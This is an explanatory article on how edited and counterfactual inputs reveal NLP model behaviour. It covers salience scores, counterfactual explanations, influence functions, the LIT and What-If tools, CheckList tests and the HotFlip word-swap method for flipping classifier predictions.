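# Visualising how new and edited inputs change an NLP model's predictions

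## What does it mean to add a data point and watch the prediction?

A natural-language-processing (NLP) model takes a text and returns a prediction about it, such as whether a review is favourable or which words in a passage answer a question. Most current models are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can look up why a text got a particular answer. A common alternative is to give the model a text, note the prediction, change the text slightly, and see whether the prediction changes.

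*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a model that classifies texts as positive or negative. The model labelled "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" positive. When an algorithm replaced "anyone" with "inadequate", the label changed to negative.

Changing one word can therefore change the model's prediction for this text, but the reason is unclear. Perhaps the positive prediction depended on "anyone", or perhaps "inadequate" is so strongly negative for this model that it would have made the prediction negative from any position. Deleting "anyone" without replacing it would help to distinguish these explanations. "Recommend it to inadequate" is also ungrammatical, and a model's predictions on ungrammatical text may be a poor guide to its predictions on ordinary reviews.

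### Texts, labels and scores

Formally, a text classifier is a function $f$ from texts to probabilities. Given a text $x$ and $K$ possible classes, it returns

$$f(x) = \big(p(y_1 \mid x; \theta), \dots, p(y_K \mid x; \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training has set, and the $K$ probabilities add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate the notation with invented scores for real film reviews. One of these, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", is negative, but the imagined model gives that class a probability of only 0.18 and so gets the review wrong. An edit that lifted the 0.18 to 0.45 would have a large effect, and the label would stay where it was.

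A *data point* is one input to a model, such as a review or a prompt. Changing an existing data point produces an *edited input*, which much of the literature calls a counterfactual input. A *label flip* is a change in the predicted class after an edit.

A *salience score* is a number attached to each word of a text, estimating how much that word contributed to one prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and describes several families of methods for getting them. Some methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how far the output moves, which makes them small editing experiments in their own right. Others use the gradient, the rate at which the output would change under a tiny nudge to the numbers that represent the word. Han, Wallace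 and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, use the version

$$s(t) = -\nabla_{e(t)} \mathcal{L}_{\hat y} \cdot e(t).$$

Here $e(t)$ is the vector representing token $t$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\hat y}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the label $\hat y$ it predicted. A word's score is positive if it supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it.

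However, a gradient score measures the effect of changes too small for anyone to type, so using it to predict the effect of a real edit means extrapolating. In another demonstration by Wallace and colleagues, BERT, a widely used language model, had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who rushed to the emergency room to see "her patient". Its top guess was "nurse", at 47.1%, against 10.0% for "doctor", and "her" and "emergency" had high salience scores. Those scores are a good reason to try changing "her" to "his", but they don't show what the model would then predict.

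*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, uses *rationale* to mean snippets of the input that support an output. Human annotators marked the snippets in its datasets, which therefore record why a person would choose the label. A model may reach the same label from different words, so the rationale of a model's prediction is only the part of the input, or the reason, that someone claims the prediction is based on.

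### The closest input with a different answer

The experiment can also run backwards: fix the outcome first, and ask which edit would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave this its standard form. In their example a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation names the values that went with the actual decision and a set of other values that would have led to a different one, with everything else constant. Ideally it changes as little as possible:

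$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $y'$ is the desired output. For a classifier, the condition means that the predicted class is $y'$. To find $x^{*}$ by computer, they take $f$ to be a single numerical score and fold the condition into the quantity to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

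The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the original. The search solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to the target. It can get stuck in a local optimum, so the method repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best solution. The other solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

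Everything then depends on $d$. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance-exam score and their race. They ask what would have to change for the prediction to equal the overall average. For one above-average student, with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0, plain squared distance gives a counterfactual grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. When they rescale each variable by how much it varies in the data, the answer becomes 3.5 and 33.1. The model, student and target are the same in both cases. Their own first suggestion is

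$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

with $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ the median absolute deviation of variable $k$, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. This distance tends to produce explanations that change few variables.

Text has no such obvious measure of distance. Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changes only one word in twelve but ruins the sentence. Wachter and colleagues saw the same difficulty with images, where changes too slight for people to notice can flip a classifier's label, apparently because the altered image falls just outside the space of real images. They argue that it matters at least as much that $x'$ comes from a possible world as that it is close to $x$. The closest earlier method they found for text, by David Martens and Foster Provost, removes words from a web page until a classifier no longer labels it "adult", but it cannot add words.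 So a *minimal edit* is the smallest label-flipping change that a particular search found, using a particular measure of distance.

Even a good counterfactual can't show that a decision didn't depend on a particular feature. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. But if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things the decision depended on. For the law-school network, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students, although the same model scored both.

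### New inputs and new training examples

In machine learning, to "add a data point" can also mean to add an example to the training data. Editing an input changes $x$ but not $\theta$, so the model stays the same. Adding a training example changes $\theta$, which can change the prediction on every text. How a model treats a certain review may have little to do with what it would have learned from training on that review.

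Influence functions address the question about learning without the cost of retraining for every example. They estimate how the parameters would shift if one training example $(x_i, y_i)$ counted for slightly more, and then how that shift would alter the loss on a test text. Before rescaling, the influence score that Han and colleagues use for BERT is

$$I_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\hat y}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i),$$

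where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that, without this example, the model should be less confident in its prediction on the test text. The theory guarantees accuracy only for strictly convex models (roughly, those whose loss has a single valley) trained until they settle, and BERT does not qualify, so they checked the scores by retraining. Removing the tenth of the training data with the most positive scores lowered confidence by 6.00% on average in sentiment analysis, against 1.67% for a random tenth. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same removal lowered confidence by 11.62%, while removing a random tenth raised it by 0.13%. The scores do seem to track something real. They are also expensive: with 10,000 training examples, scoring them all for a single test text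 took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

Han and colleagues also compared these scores with salience. In sentiment analysis, training examples that contained the test text's most salient word tended to be influential. In natural language inference, the pattern was reversed. From here on, *data point* means an input to a trained model, and *training example* means an item of training data.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

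If someone edits a review and the predicted label flips, anyone with the same model can repeat that observation, but the person's explanation of why it flipped is an interpretation and may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. They think confusing the two is dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but false explanation than with none.

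Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue against judging explanations by whether they help people. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for measures of degree, which might show that a method is faithful enough for some tasks or some kinds of input. That work is unfinished, and Sun still treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own tests. Part of Sun's thesis checks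 whether existing faithfulness measures are reliable.

A model's *behaviour* is the outputs it gives across all inputs, and its *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces them. Edited inputs show behaviour directly, but inferring mechanism from behaviour requires an extra assumption. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on external facts, not the system's internal logic. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't judge whether this assumption holds.

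### From census records to sentences

Anyone can edit one text by hand, but software helps when people want to try many edits quickly or check whether a result holds more widely. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool of the same name that lets a user pick a data point, change its values and run the model again without writing code. The tool needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The paper's main example is a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, changing capital gains from 3,411 to 20,000 raised the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991.

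The same tool can search the loaded data for the most similar record with the opposite prediction. This is a version of the counterfactual search that returns only real records. For this person, the nearest one was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had capital gains of zero. Plotting the score over the whole range of capital gains explains the apparent contradiction. About 90% of the records have no capital gains, and the network had learned to associate small gains with lower income and large ones with higher income. Either comparison alone would have suggested the wrong rule. In a case study by Wexler and colleagues, a researcher found that this kind of plot was flat for one variable on every data point examined. The researcher then checked the code and found a bug that kept the variable from ever reaching the model.

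A sentence has no columns to adjust, which makes it harder to apply the same change to many texts. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a query language for selecting groups of texts and rewrite rules for editing a whole group at once. Wu and colleagues tried it on a question-answering model that picks its answer out of a passage. Several experts suspected that other names in the passage distracted the model, for instance when a question asked for a person and the passage mentioned two. In 192 cases, the model had chosen a wrong name or number of the right type. A rule replaced each wrong choice with "#". The model then found the correct answer in 91 cases, moved to another wrong answer in 56, and chose the same place in the passage, including the "#", in 45. The distractor therefore explains a good share of these errors, but not all of them. Even so, the model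 did better than average when potential distractors were present, with answers that matched the correct ones exactly 79% of the time, compared with 68% over the whole dataset.

AllenNLP Interpret, the source of the "inadequate" example, appeared in the same year and dropped the black-box restriction. It uses the model's gradients both to compute salience scores and to choose edits. HotFlip, the algorithm behind that example, looks for word swaps that change the prediction. Input reduction removes words for as long as the prediction stays the same. In one sentence, the words "in downtown" were enough for a model to keep tagging a place name as a location. Several of the people behind the What-If Tool later combined hand edits, automatic edits, salience scores and dataset-wide figures in one browser window for language models, described in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler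 and colleagues, 2020).

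## How does an interactive tool show the effect of an edit?

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google Research released in 2020, is an open-source, browser-based program that runs alongside a model. At its simplest, it works as a demo in which someone types a text, presses a button and sees the model's prediction. Tenney and colleagues put edits, salience scores and dataset-wide figures in the same window because people had often used a separate program for each, and adapting a new one to their model could take days. The panels share one selection, so clicking a sentence in one updates the others.

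### Following one edit

Tenney and colleagues demonstrate LIT by testing how well a sentiment classifier handles negation. The classifier is a version of BERT that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They loaded the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of such sentences with human labels. A development set is labelled data that developers keep out of training so that they can check the model on it. They then searched the data table for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model had labelled correctly.

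That result surprised them, and they checked how robust it was on individual sentences, including the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." LIT's salience maps, which shade each word by its salience score, suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important to the prediction.

To check this, a user clicks on the sentence, and its text and label appear in an editing panel. The user deletes "not". LIT keeps the original sentence, because every edit has to become a new data point, according to the *UI Guide* by PAIR, one of the two Google Research teams that built LIT. The "Add and Compare" button, described in PAIR's *Components and Features*, saves the new sentence and pins the old one on screen as a reference. The predictions panel then splits in two, with the class probabilities and predicted class for the original sentence in one half and those for the edited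 sentence in the other. Many of the other panels split in the same way.

When Tenney and colleagues removed "not", the model gave the sentence a strongly positive score. They also tried keeping "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst", and the model gave "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie" a mildly positive score. The user can keep the original pinned while clicking through edited versions, since the comparison updates with each click.

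Before saving, the user also has to decide whether to change the label. The original sentence is labelled "negative", but the edited version, "It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", is praise, so the old label no longer fits. PAIR similarly warns that if an automatic word swap turns "this movie is good" into "this movie is terrible", the user should probably change the label too. The label doesn't affect the class probabilities, but if it is wrong, LIT will count a sensible prediction as an error.

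### What the two edits establish

Deleting only "not" changed the prediction from negative to strongly positive, so the rest of the sentence wasn't enough to make the prediction negative. If the model had based its negative prediction on the phrase "depression-era gangster movie", for example, and ignored "not", the prediction would have stayed negative after the edit.

However, a model can respond to "not" without handling negation properly. Imagine a much simpler classifier that gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up. Its output is the *log-odds* of the positive class, $L = \log(p/(1-p))$, which is above zero when the classifier favours "positive" and below zero when it favours "negative". For these sentences,

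$$L = b + n + v,$$

where $n$ is the contribution of "not" (zero if the word is absent), $v$ is the contribution of "ultimate" or "worst", and $b$ covers the remaining words. With a large negative $n$, this classifier would react to the deletion of "not" just as BERT did.

The second edit is harder for it to match. The original sentence came out negative, so $b + n + v_{\text{ultimate}} < 0$. The version with "worst" came out positive, so $b + n + v_{\text{worst}} > 0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

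$$v_{\text{worst}} > v_{\text{ultimate}}.$$

The simple classifier could produce both results only if it treated "worst" as a more favourable word than "ultimate", which would be very odd for a model trained on film reviews. It is much more likely that the effect of "not" in BERT depends on the word that goes with it.

| | with "ultimate" | with "worst" |
|---|---|---|
| without "not" | strongly positive | not reported |
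| with "not" | negative | mildly positive |

Filling the empty cell would show which explanation is right for this sentence. If the model adds a fixed score for each word, "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie" should score even higher than the version with "ultimate". If it combines "not" with its neighbour, the sentence should be clearly negative. Tenney and colleagues report no prediction for it, although getting one would take only one more edit.

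Even with all four cells, the evidence would come from a single sentence. "Not the worst" is a common phrase, and the model may have learned it as a unit. The edits also don't test sentences where "not" is far from the word it negates. The case study describes the scores only as "strongly" and "mildly" positive, so readers can't tell how large either effect was.

The perfect score on the 56 sentences doesn't close these gaps. A model that got 2% of such sentences wrong would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all 56 right. The case study also doesn't report how many of the 56 were negative reviews. If nearly all of them were, a model that treated "not" as evidence of a negative review would have scored almost as well.

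The salience maps were useful here mainly because they highlighted two words worth editing. What a map shows depends on the method used to compute it. LIT's simplest method, the gradient norm, shows how sensitive the output is to each word but not the direction of the effect. Another method, which produces the kind of score that Han and colleagues used, does show the direction. The user can also choose which class the map explains, for example to see which words in a negative review count towards "positive".

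Wexler and Tenney (2020) use a map of this kind to examine a wrong prediction in Google's announcement of LIT, *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. The word "laughable", they write, "seems" to raise the positive score of a film review when it shouldn't. They are right to be cautious, and the next step is to delete "laughable" and see whether the score falls.

### Comparing an edit with the rest of the data

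After a dozen edits, the data table holds a dozen sentences that look nearly alike, so LIT stores a link from each new data point to the one it came from. The table lists a new sentence directly below its source, and users can select the "parents" or "children" of any data point from a menu.

The links matter most when a user edits an already edited sentence. Suppose the user deletes "not" from a review and then changes "ultimate" to "worst". Comparing the final sentence with the version just before it isolates the effect of the second change, while comparing it with the original review shows the combined effect of both changes. Without a record of the order, the user would have to work it out by reading the sentences.

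The predictions before and after an edit are also easier to interpret when the user can see how other texts score. LIT's score plot places every data point along a horizontal line according to the probability of a chosen class, and scatters the points vertically at random so that they don't cover each other. The prediction panel would show a new class whether an edit moved the probability from 0.48 to 0.52 or from 0.05 to 0.95, but the plot would also show the size of the change. The first two points would be close together horizontally, on either side of the threshold, which is 0.5 unless the user moves it. The other two would be almost the full width of the plot apart. The plot also helps the user choose what to edit, because they can drag a box around the sentences near the threshold and try small changes on those.

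For models that return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, LIT can plot the dataset as a cloud of points that the user can rotate. Each list has hundreds of entries, so LIT uses PCA or UMAP to compress it to three dimensions. If an edited review lands in a distant cluster, the texts in that cluster may suggest how the model now represents the review. But the compression discards most of the information, so two points that look close on the screen may have very different embeddings.

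The metrics table gives accuracy, or another suitable measure, for the whole dataset, the current selection and any named group the user has saved. The figure of 56 out of 56 came from this table. Someone who suspected a problem with negation could delete "not" from all 56 sentences, correct the labels, save the new sentences as a group and compare the model's accuracy on the original and edited sentences. LIT can automate simple replacements of this kind. Tenney and colleagues group examples in the same way to compare a model's accuracy on male and female pronouns.

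For numeric and categorical fields, LIT also draws the kind of plot used to explain the capital-gains puzzle in the What-If Tool. It runs the model at ten values between the lowest and highest in the data and plots the output. A text field has no lowest or highest value, so the user has to supply alternative sentences one by one or let a program generate them.

### How the program gets its answers

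In LIT, the browser keeps track of the selected model, dataset and data points, while a Python server holds the models and data and does the computing. When the user adds the sentence without "not", the browser sends it to the server, which runs the model on it and returns the output.

The server also caches predictions, storing each one and reusing it whenever another part of LIT needs it. Tenney and colleagues credit the cache with making large models such as BERT practical for interactive use. Because LIT doesn't let users change existing data points, the stored prediction for a text can't go out of date. PAIR's stated reason for this restriction is just that it keeps the tool simple to use.

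To connect a model, a developer writes short Python code with three main functions. `predict()` takes a list of inputs and returns the model's outputs. `input_spec()` and `output_spec()` describe the input and output fields and give each a type. For natural language inference, the inputs are two text fields, a *premise* and a *hypothesis* that may or may not follow from it. The output is a field of class probabilities, specified with the list of classes and the name of the dataset field that contains the correct answer.

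The rest of LIT works from these descriptions. The part that computes accuracy searches the output for a field of class probabilities, looks up the correct answer and compares the two. The embedding map appears only if the model returns embeddings. The developer can therefore use the same page for a sentiment classifier, a translation system or a model that marks names in a text, without designing a new display for each.

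LIT's generality means more work for developers. LIT doesn't access a model's internals by itself, so a developer who wants gradient-based salience maps has to write the code that returns the gradients. Integrated gradients, a salience method that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, also requires a model that accepts altered word vectors in place of words. AllenNLP Interpret needs less work of this kind because its developers tied it closely to one software library. In LIT, LIME requires the least work from the developer because it needs only the model's predictions. It drops or masks words in many combinations, runs the model on every variant and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose weights become the salience scores. This takes many predictions, and the scores can be noisy on long texts.

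If the model isn't available to run, a developer can load a table of precomputed predictions and browse them in LIT with most of its usual plots. But PAIR notes that this mode supports neither edited inputs nor LIME. The table contains predictions only for the texts in it, and it couldn't cover every possible edit. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, a seven-word sentence has about 70,000 versions that differ from it in one word and more than two billion that differ in two. LIT has to run the model on each edited input, so it keeps the model in memory.

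Stored predictions are still useful for the original dataset. LIT needs a prediction for every data point when the page opens, and computing them can take a while with a large model. PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a setting that computes them all before the server starts. In 2020 Tenney and colleagues put LIT's practical limit at about 10,000 examples at once and acknowledged that programs without an interactive page could handle far more. PAIR's current figure is 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the speed of the server and the user's computer.

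### LIT since 2020

LIT's developers renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool in December 2022 because it now also handles tables and images, according to Wang (2022), in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*. SourceForge (2024), a site that hosts copies of the code, dates version 1.3 to 22 October 2024. That version made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service and extended its display for text-generating models to Gemini, Llama and others. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), the page for the installable package, dates version 1.3.1 to 20 December 2024.

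That was still the newest version in 2026. The project's main page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes LIT as a research project "under active development by a small team", although the team hasn't released a new version in well over a year. The software is still in use. The package directory page ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* shows 6,641 downloads in a month, but such counts usually include automatic installations, so it's unclear how many people downloaded it.

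TransformerLens, a library for studying the internal computations of language models, also builds on LIT's design, with a wrapper that supplies the three functions LIT requires. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit package*, the wrapper returns the most probable next words, embeddings, gradients and the model's attention patterns, which are weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. A researcher can type a changed sentence into LIT and see some of these internal values next to the prediction.

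### Looking up similar texts instead of editing one

LIT's panel for producing edited inputs also includes a search for similar texts. Tenney and colleagues used it to investigate an error by T5, a model that turns one text into another. They had T5 summarise news articles, and LIT plotted how closely each summary matched one written by a person. They picked an article with a middling score, whose summary contained the garbled claim that "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain", followed by a name.

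Another panel showed the probability T5 gave each word when generating it. The word "by" had a probability of 28.7%. Tenney and colleagues call this high, and it is for a choice among thousands of possible words, but the model gave more than 70% of the probability to other continuations.

They then searched T5's training data for the 25 examples whose embeddings were most similar. In these, "captain" occurred 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues take this to suggest that the training data had given T5 a strong tendency to write the wrong phrase.

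The search may well have found the source of the error, but searching is different from editing. In an edit, the user changes one part of a text and runs the model again, so any difference in the output must come from that change. The search returns other texts, which differ from the article in many ways, and the user has to notice what they have in common. Articles similar to one about a cricket captain will naturally contain the word "captain", whether or not they contributed to the error. Three uses of "replaced by" in 25 examples is not many, and the case study gives no count for 25 randomly chosen articles to compare it with.

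To test part of the explanation, the user could remove a mention of a former captain from the article and check whether the probability of "by" drops. This would show whether the phrase depends on the article, but it wouldn't show that the 25 training examples taught T5 to write it. To test that, someone would have to estimate the examples' influence or retrain the model without them, as Han and colleagues did for BERT.

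### Placing a new example on a map of the training data

LIT shows what a finished model does with two texts. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) presents a dashboard that shows how difficult a new text is for a model, judged over the whole course of its training. The task, natural language inference (NLI), is to predict whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Chan and colleagues wanted to find features that correlate with a label in the training data but are not a reason for it. For example, models often predict a contradiction when the hypothesis contains "not".

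Their display builds on data maps, a technique by Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Chan and colleagues used six, one from the end of each pass through the training data. For a text $x$ with the correct label $y$, *confidence* is the average probability that the checkpoints give to that label:

$$\text{confidence}(x, y) = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{e=1}^{6} p(y \mid x; \theta_e),$$

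where $\theta_e$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $e$. *Variability* measures how much the six probabilities differ from one another. The map plots one against the other. Training examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard, and those with high variability are ambiguous.

In one invented example, the probability of the correct label across six checkpoints is 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. In another, it is 0.5 at every checkpoint. Both examples have a confidence of 0.5, but the first is far more variable. With only the last checkpoint loaded, LIT would show 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second, but not the difference in variability.

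A session starts from a training example that isn't easy to learn and whose close neighbours have a different label. Chan and colleagues call this a "data-constrained counterfactual", although the example and its neighbours all come unedited from the dataset. Because many hard examples are mislabelled, the team kept only those on which at least 75% of the human annotators agreed. The dashboard shows the example next to similar ones with the same label and similar ones with a different label, and the user looks for what might have misled the model. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, then proposes a new premise and hypothesis in the same style.

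The user labels the new pair, and the dashboard places it on the map without retraining the model. It does this by running the six saved checkpoints on the pair and computing the pair's confidence and variability. If the pair is easy, the user can edit it and try again. The effect of each edit appears as a movement across the map.

The new pair's position depends on the user's label as well as on the text. If the user labels a neutral pair as a contradiction, a model that correctly predicts "neutral" will have low confidence in that label, and the pair will look hard. LIT's class probabilities don't have this weakness, because the model computes them without using the label. The new pair's position also isn't strictly comparable with those of the old examples, because the checkpoints have trained on the old examples and may be less confident about the new pair just because it is new.

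Chan and colleagues used the dashboard themselves and grouped their findings. In one group, the model seemed to treat any hypothesis that resembled the premise as entailed by it. For example, it predicted that a group of walkers, most of them with backpacks, were heading for something that "requires" a backpack. In another, the model seemed to label hypotheses neutral because they added details. Given the premise "A man wearing only red pants does a trick on a ladder", it predicted "neutral" for the hypothesis that the man is wearing a black shirt, although "only" rules the shirt out. They also found stereotypes. From a premise about wrestlers of unstated gender, the model predicted that two men were competing. Some of the data was also plainly wrong. The hypothesis "a bird was on rocks" appeared with two unrelated premises about children, once as a contradiction and once as entailed.

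These groups are good hypotheses about what the model relies on, but Chan and colleagues found them by reading examples and don't report how common each pattern is. The kind of edits LIT supports could test them. For example, deleting "only" makes "neutral" the right answer for the man on the ladder. If the model's probabilities barely changed after the deletion, it would be clear that the model had been ignoring the word.

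In a small trial, Chan and colleagues used the dashboard to write new examples and tested them on a second model trained on WaNLI, a dataset other researchers had designed to make models more robust. The second model got around 30% right, which is about what random guessing would achieve with three equally common labels. Chan and colleagues had set out to write difficult examples, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary text. The dashboard had measured difficulty using only the first model's checkpoints, but the examples were also hard for the second model.

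## Where do the new inputs come from?

The simplest way to get edited inputs is for a person to write them, like the LIT user who deleted "not" from a film review. Editing by hand requires only the model's predictions, and it suits questions that somebody has already thought of. But it is slow. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in a project by Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues needed four to five minutes to rewrite a text so that its correct label changed. People also miss possible edits. Given "It is great for kids", an annotator may well think of "not great" but never try replacing "kids" with "no one".

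### Rules and templates

A rule makes the same kind of change in many texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a testing method built around such rules. The user states in advance how the change should affect the prediction. In an invariance test, the prediction should stay the same, for instance when a rule swaps one city for another in a tweet about an airline. In a directional test, it should move in a specified direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests compare the predictions before and after the change, so neither needs correct labels.

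In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on commercial sentiment services. Changing the location altered the prediction of Google's service in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase raised its sentiment score by more than 0.1 in 34.6%.

CheckList can also write texts from scratch. The user turns "I didn't love the food" into a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing, and the program fills the slots in every combination. Ten options per slot give 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest the options, and the user sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists. Templates are useful for testing a specific skill, especially one that ordinary data rarely tests. For sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Microsoft and Amazon services gave the wrong answer every time. A BERT classifier trained on film-review sentences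 failed on 84.8% of them, which makes the perfect score on LIT's 56 sentences with "not" look less reassuring.

A failure rate is still hard to interpret without a baseline. The same BERT classifier failed on 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. But it had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", and Ribeiro and colleagues counted its output as neutral only when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. It also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian", so the negation explains very little of the failure.

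### Scrambling, back-translation and deletion

Some automatic edits don't need a word list. Scrambling, for example, puts a text's words in random order to test whether the model uses word order. A classifier that adds up a fixed score for each word would give the same prediction for the scrambled text. If a neural network also gives the same label, it can reach that label for that text without the original word order. If its prediction changes, the reason is less clear, because the model may just be reacting to gibberish.

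Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. It tests whether the prediction stays the same when the wording changes. The user can't choose which words change. The translation may also lose a negation or soften an insult, so someone has to read the results before calling a changed prediction a mistake.

A program can make new inputs by deleting words until the label flips, to find the words the prediction depends on. David Martens and Foster Provost did this with web pages, as described earlier. The method needs only the model's predictions, but it may need a lot of them. Suppose a classifier gives "superb" and "moving" 2 points of log-odds each, and the rest of the review −1. The total is 3. Deleting either word leaves 1, which is still positive, and only deleting both takes the total to −1. A program that tries only single deletions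 would never flip the label, which would wrongly suggest that no word matters. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since even a 12-word sentence has 4,095 sets of words to delete. Programs therefore often start with the words that have the highest salience scores. Deletion also can't reveal which new words would have changed the prediction.

### HotFlip: using the gradient to choose a word

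With access to the model's gradients, a program can estimate the effect of every possible replacement without running the model on each. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed this as a way of attacking classifiers. Suppose token $a$ stands at position $i$ of a text $x$, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the vectors that represent tokens $a$ and $b$. Swapping $a$ for $b$ changes the loss $J$ by approximately

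$$J(x_{a \to b}, y) - J(x, y) \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_i} J(x, y).$$

The gradient on the right is the slope of the loss with respect to the vector at position $i$. Multiplying it by $e_b - e_a$ gives the rise in loss if the slope stayed constant between the two words. HotFlip computes this for every position and every token in the vocabulary and picks the largest value. In an attack, $y$ is the correct label. To explain a prediction, the user sets $y$ to the label the model predicted, so that a rise in loss means the model is less confident in its prediction.

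Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula with one-hot vectors, lists as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the token in question and 0 everywhere else. Their score for a swap is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

The two versions agree for a model that looks up a vector for each token, because the chain rule gives $\partial J / \partial x_i^{(b)} = e_b^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} J$, and the same holds for $a$.

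A two-dimensional example shows both the use of the formula and its weakness. Imagine a classifier whose log-odds for "positive" depend on one word vector, $L = 2e_1 + e_2$, and let "good" have the vector $(1, 0)$. Then $L = 2$, the probability of "positive" is $p = 0.881$, and the loss, $-\log p$, is 0.127. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)(2, 1) = (-0.238, -0.119)$. If "dull" has the vector $(-1, 0.5)$, the estimated rise in loss is

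$$(-2,\ 0.5) \cdot (-0.238,\ -0.119) = 0.477 - 0.060 = 0.417.$$

| Replacement for "good" | Vector | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise | New probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "decent" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.82 |
| "dull" | (−1, 0.5) | 0.417 | 1.574 | 0.18 |

The estimate is good for the nearby word and far too low for the distant one. It would give "dull" a probability of about 0.58 and leave the label unchanged, but the label actually flips. The two words are ranked correctly only because the log-odds in this example are a linear function of the vector. With a neural network the ranking may be wrong, so the program should run the model on the chosen edit before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

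For a 12-word sentence and a 10,000-word vocabulary, one forward run and one backward run replace roughly 120,000 forward runs. To make several swaps, HotFlip keeps a handful of the most promising edited texts and recomputes the gradient after each change.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a model that reads news items letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto moved the prediction from "World", at 57%, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Swapping whole words is more likely to change the meaning, so for a sentiment classifier they required the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar vector. They also did not replace very common words such as "the". With these limits, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly, for example by replacing "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review.

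With these limits, HotFlip searches for near-synonyms that change the model's prediction when they shouldn't. AllenNLP Interpret produced "recommend it to inadequate" because, without the limits, HotFlip picks whichever word changes the prediction most.

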